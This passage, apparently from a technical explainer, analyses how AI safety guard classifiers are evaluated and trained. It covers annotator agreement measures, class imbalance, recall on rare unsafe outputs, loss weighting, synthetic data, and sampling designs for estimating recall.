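kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if they assigned labels at random but each kept their own overall share of each label. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything and 0 if they do no better than chance. In this example, each rater marks 1.5% of items unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.015² + 0.985² = 0.97045. The raters agree on 98% of items, only about one percentage point above chance, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.97045) / (1 − 0.97045), or about 0.32.

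Kappa also changes with the base rate. Suppose two of the invented annotators each recognise 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly mark 2% of the others as unsafe. If half of the outputs are unsafe, they agree on 82% and their kappa is 0.63. If 1% are unsafe, they agree on 96% but their kappa is only 0.22, even though their error rates are the same. Comparing kappas from datasets with different base rates is therefore risky, as is assuming that a kappa from a test set with many unsafe items would hold for ordinary traffic.

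Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items the raters mark unsafe, so it is close to zero when the unsafe class is rare. For the two raters with 1,000 items, AC1 is 0.98 and kappa is 0.32.

Areias and colleagues report an example of this. For individual messages, AC1 was 0.88, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was only 0.60. These figures are consistent with raw agreement of about 90% and about one label in seven marking a risk. For whole conversations, most of which contained risk, the two measures were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. The psychologists generally agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but sometimes disagreed about where it began, by about two turns on average.

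So reporting only AC1 can make agreement on a rare class look much better than reporting only kappa. For a system meant to catch unsafe outputs, agreement on the unsafe class is easier to interpret than either measure. Publishing the full table of counts would be better still, because readers could calculate any of these measures from it.

### Hard cases and near misses

Agreement depends heavily on which items the annotators see. For AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts to which a group of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators rated each prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. With these ratings reduced to safe or harmful, kappa was a moderate 0.55.

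Ferrao and colleagues report that most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings rather than across the line between safe and harmful, but a disagreement can be both, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours on opposite sides of that line. If safe and harmful prompts were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that pairs of annotators disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful roughly 22% of the time. Many of the disagreements changed the final label, even if most were small on the four-point scale.

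*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, also reports lower agreement on harder items. For each item, ten annotators judged whether it broke a particular rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels, which came from a language model, 88.1% of the time for basic queries and 72.6% of the time for responses designed to be close to the policy's boundary.

The three experts who worked with Li and colleagues agreed much more often, with all three giving the same label to 97.88% of responses before adjudication. Their training and the detailed specification for each kind of harm probably helped, and their cases may also have been easier. High agreement shows that experts interpret a specification in the same way, but they can do that even when it draws the lines between labels in the wrong places.

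With three labels, some disagreements are worse than others. Confusing safe with unsafe is a bigger mistake than confusing safe with sensitive, but ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost, such as 1 for labels that are one step apart and 2 for labels that are two steps apart:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

For example, two pairs of raters might each label 300 items, with every rater using each label 100 times. Each pair agrees on 240 items, so ordinary kappa is 0.70 for both. If weighted kappa gives a one-step disagreement a penalty of 1 and a disagreement between safe and unsafe a penalty of 2, the total penalty expected by chance is about 267. If the first pair's 60 disagreements are all one step apart, their total penalty is 60 and weighted kappa is about 0.78. If the second pair's are all between safe and unsafe,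 their total penalty is 120 and weighted kappa is 0.55.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, uses weighted kappa to measure agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators. Weighting raised kappa from 0.64 to 0.67, and the researchers suggest that many of the disagreements came from borderline cases, but a rise of 0.03 is fairly weak evidence for this. The weighting also relies on ordering the labels by severity, and with the labels safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, it isn't obvious where refusal belongs. A middle label that means "depends on context" has the same problem, since such content isn't necessarily less harmful than unsafe content.

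### Comparing outputs in pairs

Annotators can also compare outputs instead of grading them. A strict annotator and a lenient one may disagree about how bad an output must be to count as unsafe but still agree about which of two outputs is worse. Wang and colleagues used comparisons to check their five levels of risk. Three annotators made 1,500 comparisons in total and could declare a tie.

When annotators compared the risk of two items from different levels, 71.0% of their answers matched the intended order. Counting ties as successes raises this to 89.2%, but by that measure an annotator who called every pair a tie would score 100%. Annotators reversed the order in 15.8% of comparisons between neighbouring levels and 5.8% of comparisons between levels further apart. When both items came from the same level, annotators judged their risk to be equal only 67.6% of the time, so people can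 also see differences within a level.

Comparing two outputs can show that one is worse, but not whether either is unsafe, so someone still has to decide where in the ranking the unsafe class begins. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to find rare unsafe outputs. The 10,000 outputs in the worked example form almost 50 million pairs, and only about 2% of those include an unsafe output. Comparisons are more useful for checking existing labels or ranking outputs already suspected of being unsafe.

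### Is disagreement error or information?

Adjudication assumes that a disagreement has a right answer under the policy and that a better-informed person can find it. This is often true, as when an annotator misses a reference to a weapon because they don't recognise the slang.

Wróbel and colleagues instead treat disagreement as information about ambiguity and social norms. They decline to report agreement statistics on the grounds that these assume a single correct label. Their case for keeping the votes is strong, but their reason for omitting the statistics is less convincing, because a measure of agreement describes how often people give the same answer, whether or not a correct one exists. Without it, it is harder to tell whether a vote share of 50% reflects a contested text or careless volunteers.

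*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement, all of which a majority vote treats the same way. Annotators may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for better training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or annotators may hold different values, so the operator has to decide how to take those differences into account.

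The disagreement that Tasawong and colleagues report over criticism of Thailand's royal family could involve any of these causes. An annotator who thinks such criticism is illegal has made a factual mistake, which a colleague can correct. The policy is also ambiguous. It requires text to be appropriate "in terms of tradition and regulation", but lawful criticism may still go against tradition, and the policy doesn't specify which takes priority. Even if the researchers clarified this, two Thais who understood the law and the policy perfectly could disagree about whether a chatbot should write such criticism. An adjudicator could choose between their labels but would have no mistake to correct.

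A small panel is also a poor measure of a contested norm. Suppose 60% of a population would call a text safe and 40% would call it unsafe. If four people chosen at random vote under the rule that makes a tie sensitive, the text has a 47.5% chance of being labelled safe, a 34.6% chance of being labelled sensitive and a 17.9% chance of being labelled unsafe. This variation comes only from the choice of annotators. The annotators for Tasawong and colleagues were all students at leading universities, whose views may differ from those of other people in their countries.

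To find out why annotators disagree, Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model to predict each annotator's labels from the concepts present in a text, such as a mention of weapons. Comparing these models can show that one annotator treats a concept as unsafe while another ignores it. The method needs no extra work from annotators, and the simple models predicted more than 80% of labels correctly when the annotators were language models. But a person still has to work out whether a difference comes from the policy's wording or from the annotators' values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often requires a choice between values.

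For the unsafe class, it is usually better to start by treating disagreement as error, because few people will defend instructions for a bomb, whatever their values. One vote for unsafe against three for safe is a good reason to look at the item again, since the one annotator may have noticed what the others missed. Disagreement about values is more likely to concern sensitive content, where the individual votes can help an operator decide what its own service should allow. *AURA-Eval* keeps those votes alongside the adjudicated label, so they can be used both to find possible errors and to inform an operator's policy.

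## Why is recall on the unsafe class hard to raise?

The guard in the worked example has 55% recall on the unsafe class. Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it also causes more false alarms. It's much harder to improve the ranking so that more unsafe outputs score above the safe and sensitive ones.

In published results, a model that simply labels more items "unsafe" can look like a better one. *BraveGuard* (2026) compares a guard for AI agents that operate computers with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On one benchmark, Llama had higher recall than BraveGuard (98.3% against 63.9%) and a higher F1 (70.6 against 68.2), but lower accuracy (55.2% against 67.4%). These figures imply that about 55% of the test items were unsafe, and that Llama wrongly flagged roughly 97% of the safe items while BraveGuard flagged about 28%. Labelling every item unsafe would have given an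 F1 of about 71, so Llama's high recall shows almost no ability to tell the two classes apart.

Comparing recall at the same precision avoids this problem. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk model for a large online platform that sorts items into Black, Gray and White. It measures recall on Black at a threshold where precision is at least 95%, and reports a gain of 15.1 percentage points. Flagging items more readily could not produce that gain by itself. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 1,000 items they used to measure recall, which biases the results upward. Of those items, 596 were Black, so Black was not a rare class in this test.

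### Too few unsafe examples, and too little variety

Unsafe examples are hard to collect. Chu and colleagues started with 21,012 different prompts from users of a Taiwanese chatbot. Two automatic tools narrowed these to 930, and annotators labelled 48 of those as unsafe. Another 621 came from an online forum, where people write differently from how they write to a chatbot.

A guard can do well on the kinds of harm it has seen often and badly on others. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which presents another guard for computer-using agents, reports 81.3% recall on 3,200 unsafe requests from a dataset built by others. Recall was 96.5% for malicious code but only 43.0% for abuse of computing resources. The researchers attribute the weak results to poor coverage of the harms involved, so adding more examples of malicious code would do little to improve them.

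*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of variety more directly. Its system for moderating social media posts keeps a library of labelled cases and retrieves the 16 most similar to each new post. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label (safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk). Expanding the library from 1,000 to 40,000 cases raised average recall across the four labels from 60.7% to 83.6%. But when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases were near-duplicates, average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5. The system relies on voting rather than a trained classifier, but near-duplicates probably add little information to a classifier's training data too.

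### Safe items dominate the training loss

Training adjusts a guard to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For one output, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the guard gives to the correct label. Suppose that, partway through training on the 10,000 outputs, the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 for every safe output and 0.30 for every unsafe one. Each unsafe output has a loss of 1.20, about 40 times that of a safe output. But the 9,200 safe outputs have a total loss of about 280, compared with 120 for the 100 unsafe ones. Small improvements on safe outputs can therefore reduce the total loss more than large improvements on unsafe outputs.

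*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a teaching example of what usually happens when one class is rare. An image classifier trained on 90 images of trucks and 400 of each other class had high precision but very low recall on trucks. It labelled most of the trucks it missed as cars, the most similar class with plenty of examples. Similarly, a three-way guard will probably label most of the unsafe content it misses as "sensitive".

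Lu and colleagues found a similar effect without any training. With equal numbers of cases for each label, the lowest recall for any label was 76.6%. It fell to 71.9% when the largest label had twice as many cases as the smallest, 63.7% at four to one and 51.4% at eight to one. A common label has more cases near any new post, so it tends to get more votes. Lu and colleagues don't say which label had the lowest recall, and it may not have been high-risk. Still, each doubling of the imbalance reduced recall by more than the last, and the worked example is much more imbalanced, with 92 safe outputs for every unsafe one.

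Recall can also be low when a guard has learned the correct probabilities. If an output has a 30% chance of being unsafe and a 60% chance of being sensitive, labeling it "sensitive" gives the best accuracy. The operator may still want to stop that output, but this requires a different decision rule rather than a better guard.

### How wrong labels affect a rare class

If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 9,200 safe outputs as unsafe, they add 92 false examples to the 100 true ones, so nearly half of the examples labeled unsafe are wrong. Wrongly marking 1% of the unsafe outputs as safe would remove only one example from the unsafe class.

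Random labelling mistakes do limited damage when the guard has plenty of training data. If one ordinary safe output in 100 is labelled unsafe, the guard learns to give such outputs a score of about 0.01, still far below that of a clearly unsafe output. With only 100 truly unsafe examples, it may fit the mistakes instead. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage, however much data there is. If the 92 safe outputs mislabelled as unsafe are all news reports about war, the guard will learn to flag war reporting, and an operator who raises the threshold to stop the false alarms will lose recall.

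The data of Chu and colleagues could contain the opposite pattern, with unsafe messages labelled safe. They took their safe examples from messages that their automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity, so an unsafe message that the tools missed could be among them. The tools would be most likely to miss local slang, which the new guard was meant to recognise. The test set came from the same pool, so the guard could be marked correct for missing such a message too.

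### Overlap with the sensitive class

Some unsafe outputs closely resemble sensitive ones. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Bangla prompts at four levels: Safe, Offensive, Harmful and Severe. Six language models together labelled only 12.3% of Severe prompts correctly, and labelled 47.5% Harmful and 34.1% Safe. An operator who blocked all prompts labelled Harmful or Severe would still have stopped only about 60% of the Severe ones.

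Part of the confusion probably comes from the labels. Kabir and colleagues assigned levels based on each prompt's category in its original dataset, without checking prompts individually. In one dataset, they labeled every prompt about crime Severe and every prompt about privacy or property Harmful. A model that judged each prompt separately would often disagree with these labels.

The classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on these labels mislabelled only 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script as Safe. But 576 of the 698 Safe test prompts were product complaints that the researchers had used templates to write from reviews. It is much easier to tell a complaint about a late parcel from a request for a weapon than to tell sensitive content from unsafe content.

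High recall on the unsafe class is also less impressive when the test set has almost no items from the middle class. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that labels items safe, suspicious or malicious according to whether they contain malicious instructions. It found 99.4% of 311 malicious items, but the test set had only six suspicious ones, of which it labelled one correctly and four as malicious. Six items are too few to estimate recall on the suspicious class, or how often the detector would confuse suspicious and malicious items in a more realistic mix.

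CaseLaw has better evidence on this point, from 5,000 test posts at four risk levels. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on labelled posts), and its recall was 85.0% on safe posts, 71.0% on low-risk, 74.0% on mid-risk and 76.2% on high-risk. The two middle levels did worst, as expected, because their posts can be confused with the level above or below. The case library raised recall on high-risk posts to 90.1% and precision from 81.2% to 85.3%. Because precision rose too, better separation of the levels is a more likely explanation than a greater tendency to label posts high-risk.

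Scores may not show where the classes overlap. Three guards often scored the sensitive items in SEA-SafeguardBench as clearly safe or clearly harmful, though Tasawong and colleagues had expected middling scores. If sensitive items get the same very high scores as harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

### Differences between training data and real use

People may also express the same harm in a form that was missing from the training data. Kabir and colleagues wrote each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla and another language. A classifier trained only on Bangla script had an average F1 of 87.2 on that script but 39.4 on Latin letters. One trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. Training on all three forms gave scores between 84.4 and 88.3. The meaning and labels were the same throughout, so the form caused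 the failures. However, software produced the Latin-letter and mixed versions, and real users' spelling is probably less regular.

Local habits of speech can also lower recall. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in the test by Chu and colleagues. About 69% of the missed prompts used a style of question common on Taiwanese forums, which looks like idle curiosity but often conveys an insult or a sexual remark.

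Recall can also fall when the policy changes after training. Lu and colleagues changed the labels of 20% of their posts by adding exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person. The fine-tuned model's recall on high-risk posts fell from 76.2% to 66.2%, while the case library's fell from 90.1% to 83.8%. The comparison favours the library because they updated its labels but did not retrain the other model. Relabelling cases is usually quicker than retraining, though, so the library still has a practical advantage.

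### What SEA-SafeguardBench shows about relying on the prompt

Tasawong and colleagues examined how LlamaGuard-3 8B classified pairs of prompts and responses. It labelled both parts correctly in 87% of pairs where both were safe, but did much worse on the others:

- If both parts were harmful, it labelled both safe in 25% of pairs and only the response safe in another 16%. It therefore missed 41% of these harmful responses.
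- If the prompt was harmful but the response was safe, it labelled both safe in 41% of pairs, so it missed the harmful prompt.
- If the prompt was safe but the response was harmful, it misclassified over 99% of pairs, often labelling both parts safe.

A pair counts toward the 99% if the guard either misses the harmful response or mistakenly flags the safe prompt, so the figure may overstate how often the guard misses responses. The group may also include many sensitive pairs. If the error analysis treats sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, as the main results do, a pair whose prompt and response are both sensitive falls into this group.

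The researchers then hid the prompt while the guard classified the response. When both the prompt and the response were harmful, the guard flagged only the prompt in 26% of pairs, up from 16%. When only the prompt was harmful, it flagged both in 1% of pairs, down from 4%. A harmful prompt therefore makes the guard more likely to flag the response, whether or not the response is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues call this a shortcut, and it would be easy to learn from training data in which most harmful responses follow harmful prompts.

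But hiding safe prompts made little difference, which suggests that they were not causing the guard's errors. More likely, the guard could not detect the harm in many of these responses from their text alone, and there was no harmful prompt to indicate it. A test made up mostly of harmful prompts could therefore overstate how well a guard would catch dangerous advice given in reply to an innocent question. Adding such replies to the training data, along with refusals of harmful requests, would make the prompt a less reliable predictor of the response's label.

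### Changing how much each example counts

The simplest remedy is a class weight, which multiplies the loss for every item in a class:

weighted loss = −w × log p

A common choice of class weight is w = N / (K × n), where N is the number of training items, K is the number of classes and n is the number of items in the class. In the worked example, this gives weights of 0.36 for safe, 4.8 for sensitive and 33.3 for unsafe, so all three classes have the same total weight.

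Much of the effect can be a mere shift. Suppose a guard has two labels and fits its training data perfectly. Giving unsafe items a weight w, and all others a weight of 1, changes a true probability p into this score:

score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If a guard fits its training data perfectly and unsafe examples have a weight w of 99, an output with a 1% chance of being unsafe gets a score of 0.5. The order of the outputs stays the same, so the operator could get the same result by lowering the threshold after training. Real guards don't fit perfectly, and weighting may help them learn more about what makes an output unsafe, but it may also lead them to memorise a few examples. Kabir and colleagues used class weights but report no version without them, so we can't tell from their results how much the weights helped.

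Oversampling repeats the rare examples. Showing each unsafe output 92 times has roughly the same effect as giving it a weight of 92, but the guard still trains on only 100 different unsafe outputs. Undersampling discards common examples, which reduces the compute needed for training but removes some of the variety in safe content.

Focal loss, which researchers first developed for detecting objects in images, reduces the weight of items that the guard already classifies well:

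focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Focal loss with γ = 2 reduces the total loss in the earlier example from 280 to about 0.25 for the safe outputs, and from 120 to 59 for the unsafe ones. Training can then concentrate on the difficult items, which may improve the ranking. But mislabelled items also look difficult. If 92 safe outputs are labelled unsafe and the guard gives those labels a probability of 0.03, their total focal loss is about 304, roughly five times that of the 100 true unsafe examples. Focal loss is therefore risky unless someone has checked the labels.

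Logit adjustment corrects for how common each class was in training. A logit is the raw number z behind a label's score. In its simplest form, the method chooses the label with the highest adjusted number:

adjusted number = z − τ × log(class share in training)

Here τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1 and the class shares from the worked example, raw numbers of 3 for safe, 1 for sensitive and −0.5 for unsafe become about 3.1, 3.7 and 4.1, so the label changes from safe to unsafe. The guard's original probability for unsafe was only 2.6%, but that is 2.6 times the base rate of 1%, a higher ratio than for either of the other labels.

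With two labels, making this correction after training only moves the threshold. Another version adds τ × log(class share) to each raw number during training and removes it afterwards. This can change what the guard learns, so it could improve the ranking, but testing that would require comparing it with an ordinary guard at the same precision.

### Natural or balanced training data: the TWGuard experiment

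Chu and colleagues trained TWGuard on a set in which 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, and compared it with versions trained on two balanced sets, only one of which included synthetic unsafe prompts. The false positive rate below is the share of safe prompts that the guard flagged as unsafe.

| Training set | Prompts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural, 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% |
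| Balanced, with synthetic prompts | 2,336 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Balanced, without synthetic prompts | 1,078 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The first two sets each contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts. The researchers got the balance by using about 1,168 safe prompts instead of 15,100.

The Qwen Team found that the training mix changes how strict a guard is, so a shift in the scores probably explains part of the result. If nothing else changed, a prompt scored at 10% by the naturally trained guard would be scored at about 59% by the balanced one. The shift would catch more unsafe prompts but also flag more safe ones. The balanced guard had also seen much less variety in safe prompts, so it may have been worse at recognising them.

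The ranking seems to have become slightly worse. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds, was 0.970 for the natural set and 0.950 for the balanced one. But the experiment changed both the class proportions and the amount of data. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping all 16,267 prompts and giving the unsafe ones more weight.

The differences also come from very few prompts. On a test set of 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the balanced guard caught three more unsafe prompts than the natural guard and wrongly flagged four more safe ones. If the same rates held for the 10,000 outputs in the worked example, the natural guard would find 94 unsafe outputs with about 19 false alarms, a precision of roughly 83%. The balanced guard would find 96 with about 93 false alarms, a precision of roughly 51%.

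Even in the "natural" set, nearly half of the unsafe prompts were synthetic, and most of the rest came from the forum. Annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts among the 21,012 from the chatbot, or 0.23%.

Local training data had a much larger effect than the class balance. Before this training, Llama Guard 3, TWGuard's base model, had 56.4% recall and a 2.6% false positive rate. Training on the natural set raised recall to 94.0% and cut the false positive rate to 0.2%, so predicting unsafe more often cannot alone explain the improvement.

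### Making and finding new unsafe examples

New examples can improve the ranking because they may contain information that reweighting can't supply. Chu and colleagues made synthetic examples from 882 safe or borderline prompts. A language model with its safeguards removed wrote three variants of each that were more harmful than the original, and annotators kept 633 of them. Adding these to the balanced training set lowered recall from 97.7% to 96.2% and roughly halved false alarms, while the area under the curve hardly changed. In this test, the synthetic prompts mainly made the guard less likely to predict unsafe.

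*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger synthetic three-way dataset, with about 870,000 samples per language. A language model rated each item ten times on a five-step scale from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. Items with an average below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and those in between sensitive. The researchers discarded prompts whose label differed from the one they had requested. They also removed items that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently. Synthetic safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard trained on them could learn to recognise grammar instead of harm.

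Native speakers then checked 3,200 samples and rated 8.24% as low quality, with problems in both the writing and the label. Errors at that rate would outnumber the examples in a class making up 1% of the data, but they do less damage when the classes are closer in size. The largest SEA-Guard model's area under the precision-recall curve was 4.4 points higher than ShieldGemma's on prompts and 20 points higher on responses, so it ranked examples better. However, the two guards have different base models, so the synthetic data may not account for the whole improvement. Discarding prompts with unexpected labels could also have removed some of the hardest and most useful examples.

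A guard can use new examples without training if it retrieves similar labelled cases when it classifies a message. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Wysa, which makes a mental-health chatbot. For messages about child abuse, retrieval raised GPT-4.1 nano's recall from 2.7% to 50.0% and its precision from 66.7% to 79.6%. Lowering a threshold usually reduces precision, so the model probably became better at recognising these messages. For panic attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose from 56.3% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 90.7% to 63.5%. Some or all of that gain could come from a lower effective threshold for predicting a panic attack. These labels are kinds of risk rather than levels of severity, but changes in recall and precision can be compared in the same way for an unsafe class.

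Active learning uses the current guard to choose which real outputs annotators label next, then trains the guard on those labels. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used it to find rare kinds of harmful content in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). In the worked example, annotators who read the 945 outputs that the guard labelled sensitive or unsafe would find 85 unsafe ones, compared with about nine in a random sample of the same size. Training on these examples could improve the ranking, but it also shifts the scores upwards because unsafe content is overrepresented among them.

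The 85 would include none of the 15 unsafe outputs that the guard labelled safe, and those may be the examples it most needs. To find them, annotators also have to read some of the outputs that the guard labelled safe.

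## How can recall be measured when unsafe outputs are rare?

Recall on the unsafe class depends on how many unsafe outputs the guard missed, so reviewers also have to check outputs that it didn't label unsafe. Suppose they read only the 125 outputs that the invented guard labelled unsafe, and find that 55 really are unsafe. Precision is then 44%, but recall could be 100%, 55% or 10%, depending on whether the guard missed 0, 45 or 495 other unsafe outputs.

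For *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues sent the same 1,260 harmful prompts to two chatbots in January 2025, one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-3.5 labelled each reply safe, unsafe or unknown. The researchers checked the unsafe and unknown replies by hand. They did not check the safe ones because there were too many, and they acknowledged this gap.

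| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled unsafe | 20 | 161 |
| Labelled unknown | 4 | 3 |
| Confirmed unsafe by hand, from both groups | 15 | 151 |
| Labelled safe and not checked | 1,236 | 1,096 |

The reported rates of unsafe replies, 1.2% for o3-mini and 12% for DeepSeek-R1, are therefore minimums. OpenAI's system blocked 565 of the prompts, which leaves 671 unchecked replies from o3-mini. If 2% of each chatbot's unchecked replies were unsafe, the totals would rise to about 28 for o3-mini and 173 for DeepSeek-R1, and the gap would shrink from tenfold to sixfold. The ranking is much more certain than the ratio, because about 20% of o3-mini's unchecked replies would have to be unsafe to match DeepSeek-R1's total, even if GPT-3.5 had missed none of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe replies. Still, the researchers found o3-mini's unsafe replies more borderline, so GPT-3.5 may well have missed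 a larger share of them than of DeepSeek-R1's.

### The make-up of the test set

Because precision depends on the base rate, it also depends on the make-up of the test set. The table below compares the invented guard's results on the original 10,000 outputs with its results on a test set of 1,000 outputs from each class, assuming the same error rates within each class:

| | Natural rates | Equal classes |
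|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe outputs labelled unsafe | 55 of 100 | 550 of 1,000 |
| Sensitive outputs labelled unsafe | 40 of 700 | 57 of 1,000 |
| Safe outputs labelled unsafe | 30 of 9,200 | 3 of 1,000 |
| **Recall on unsafe** | **55%** | **55%** |
| **Precision on unsafe** | **44%** | **90%** |

The guard is the same in both columns, but the second test set has many more unsafe outputs to find and far fewer safe ones to mislabel.

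GPT-3.5's labels in the comparison by Arrieta and colleagues show the same effect. With blocked prompts excluded, GPT-3.5 wrongly labelled about 1% of each chatbot's replies as unsafe. But 92% of its unsafe labels were correct for DeepSeek-R1, compared with only 65% for o3-mini, which gave far fewer unsafe replies.

Lu and colleagues also tested CaseLaw on a balanced set of 5,000 prompts, with 1,000 in each of five categories. For violence, it had 94.5% precision and 92.2% recall, which implies about 54 false alarms among the 4,000 other prompts. If violent prompts made up 1% of traffic and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, CaseLaw would find about 92 of the 100 violent prompts in every 10,000 and raise about 133 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 41%.

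If the base rates are known, an operator can correct for the test set's make-up by reweighting each class to its natural frequency. In the balanced set above, multiplying the unsafe count by 0.1, the sensitive count by 0.7 and the safe count by 9.2 brings precision back to 44%. However, this estimate depends heavily on just three mislabelled safe outputs. With only one, the corrected precision would be 53%, and with seven it would be 35%. A balanced set can therefore measure recall on unsafe content well but contain too few safe items to measure precision.

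*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, uses a better design for a set that already has labels. It keeps every illicit transaction and only a weighted sample of the legitimate ones. Up to 30% of that sample is reserved for the legitimate transactions most likely to cause false alarms. Recall is then exactly what it would be on the full benchmark, and only precision has to be estimated. A guard model would be tested on every known unsafe output and a sample of the rest. This reduces the number of outputs the model has to classify, but it can't reveal unsafe outputs that nobody has labelled yet.

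F1 includes precision, so it also changes with the share of positives in the test set. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a test of whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 98.6 on a part of the test where 97.3% of pairs match, but 18.5 on a part where 10.2% match. The paper therefore reports only recall for the separate parts.

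Recall depends on the kinds of unsafe item in a test, not on the number of safe items. On a test with nine requests for malicious code for every request to abuse computing resources, HazardAuditor's recall would be 91%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 48%, because HazardAuditor is much worse at catching requests to abuse computing resources. Researchers can write as many unsafe test items as they like, but the measured recall applies to real use only if the test items have a similar mix of harms and similar wording to real ones.

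### How many unsafe items are enough?

A recall estimate from a sample comes with a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true recall. For a random sample, the number of unsafe items they need is roughly:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the expected recall and d is the margin of error. For a recall near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 unsafe items. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, annotators have to label about 13,800 random outputs to find that many.

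| Expected recall and margin | Unsafe items | Random outputs at a 1% base rate | Random outputs at 0.3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90%, within 5 points | 138 | 13,800 | 46,000 |
| 90%, within 2 points | 864 | 86,400 | 288,000 |
| 55%, within 5 points | 380 | 38,000 | 127,000 |

The invented guard's 55% recall is based on 100 unsafe outputs, which annotators found by labelling 10,000 outputs. If these are treated as a random sample of its traffic, the confidence interval for recall is about 45% to 65%. Measuring recall for a single kind of harm requires even more labelling. If one in ten unsafe outputs concerns self-harm, measuring recall on those to within 5 points takes ten times as many random outputs as measuring overall recall to the same precision.

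### Sampling by score band

Most outputs in a random sample are obviously safe. Reviewers can estimate recall with less reading by dividing the outputs into bands by the guard's score, reading a larger share of the higher bands, and weighting the results. If they read one in five outputs from a band, each unsafe output they find there counts as five.

The guard's three labels can serve as rough bands. Suppose that reviewers read all of the outputs labelled unsafe, half of those labelled sensitive and a fifth of those labelled safe. On average, they would find:

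| Guard's label | Outputs | Read | Unsafe found | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 125 | 125 | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Sensitive | 820 | 410 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Safe | 9,055 | 1,811 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 2,346 | 73 | | **100** |

Estimated recall is 55%, with a margin of about 10 points for this batch of outputs. A plain random sample of 2,346 outputs would have a margin of about 18 points, and reviewers would have to read roughly 4,800 randomly sampled outputs to match the weighted design's margin.

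Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom band. If the reviewers found none of the 15 unsafe outputs that the guard labelled safe, they would estimate recall at 65%. Narrower bands can help, because reviewers can then read more of the outputs that the guard only just labelled safe. But every output must have some chance of selection. If the reviewers skip the lowest scores, they can't find the unsafe outputs with those scores, and weighting can't correct for the omission.

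*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a design of this kind on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. Few paragraphs are about wages, so the researchers took 60 from each of ten bands and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged very close to the true recall of 95.0%, and their spread was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. These figures are probably standard deviations, in which case random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

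The gain depends on how well the scores predict the classifier's mistakes. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bands with sampling that favours the items in each band that the classifier seems most likely to get wrong. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without bands was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On another set of digits, adding bands reduced efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20. These tests measured overall error rates rather than recall on a rare class, so they support the method more than they support any particular saving in labels.

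A guard's own scores are also a poor way to find its most confident mistakes. Scores from a second guard trained on different data would probably help reviewers find more of them.

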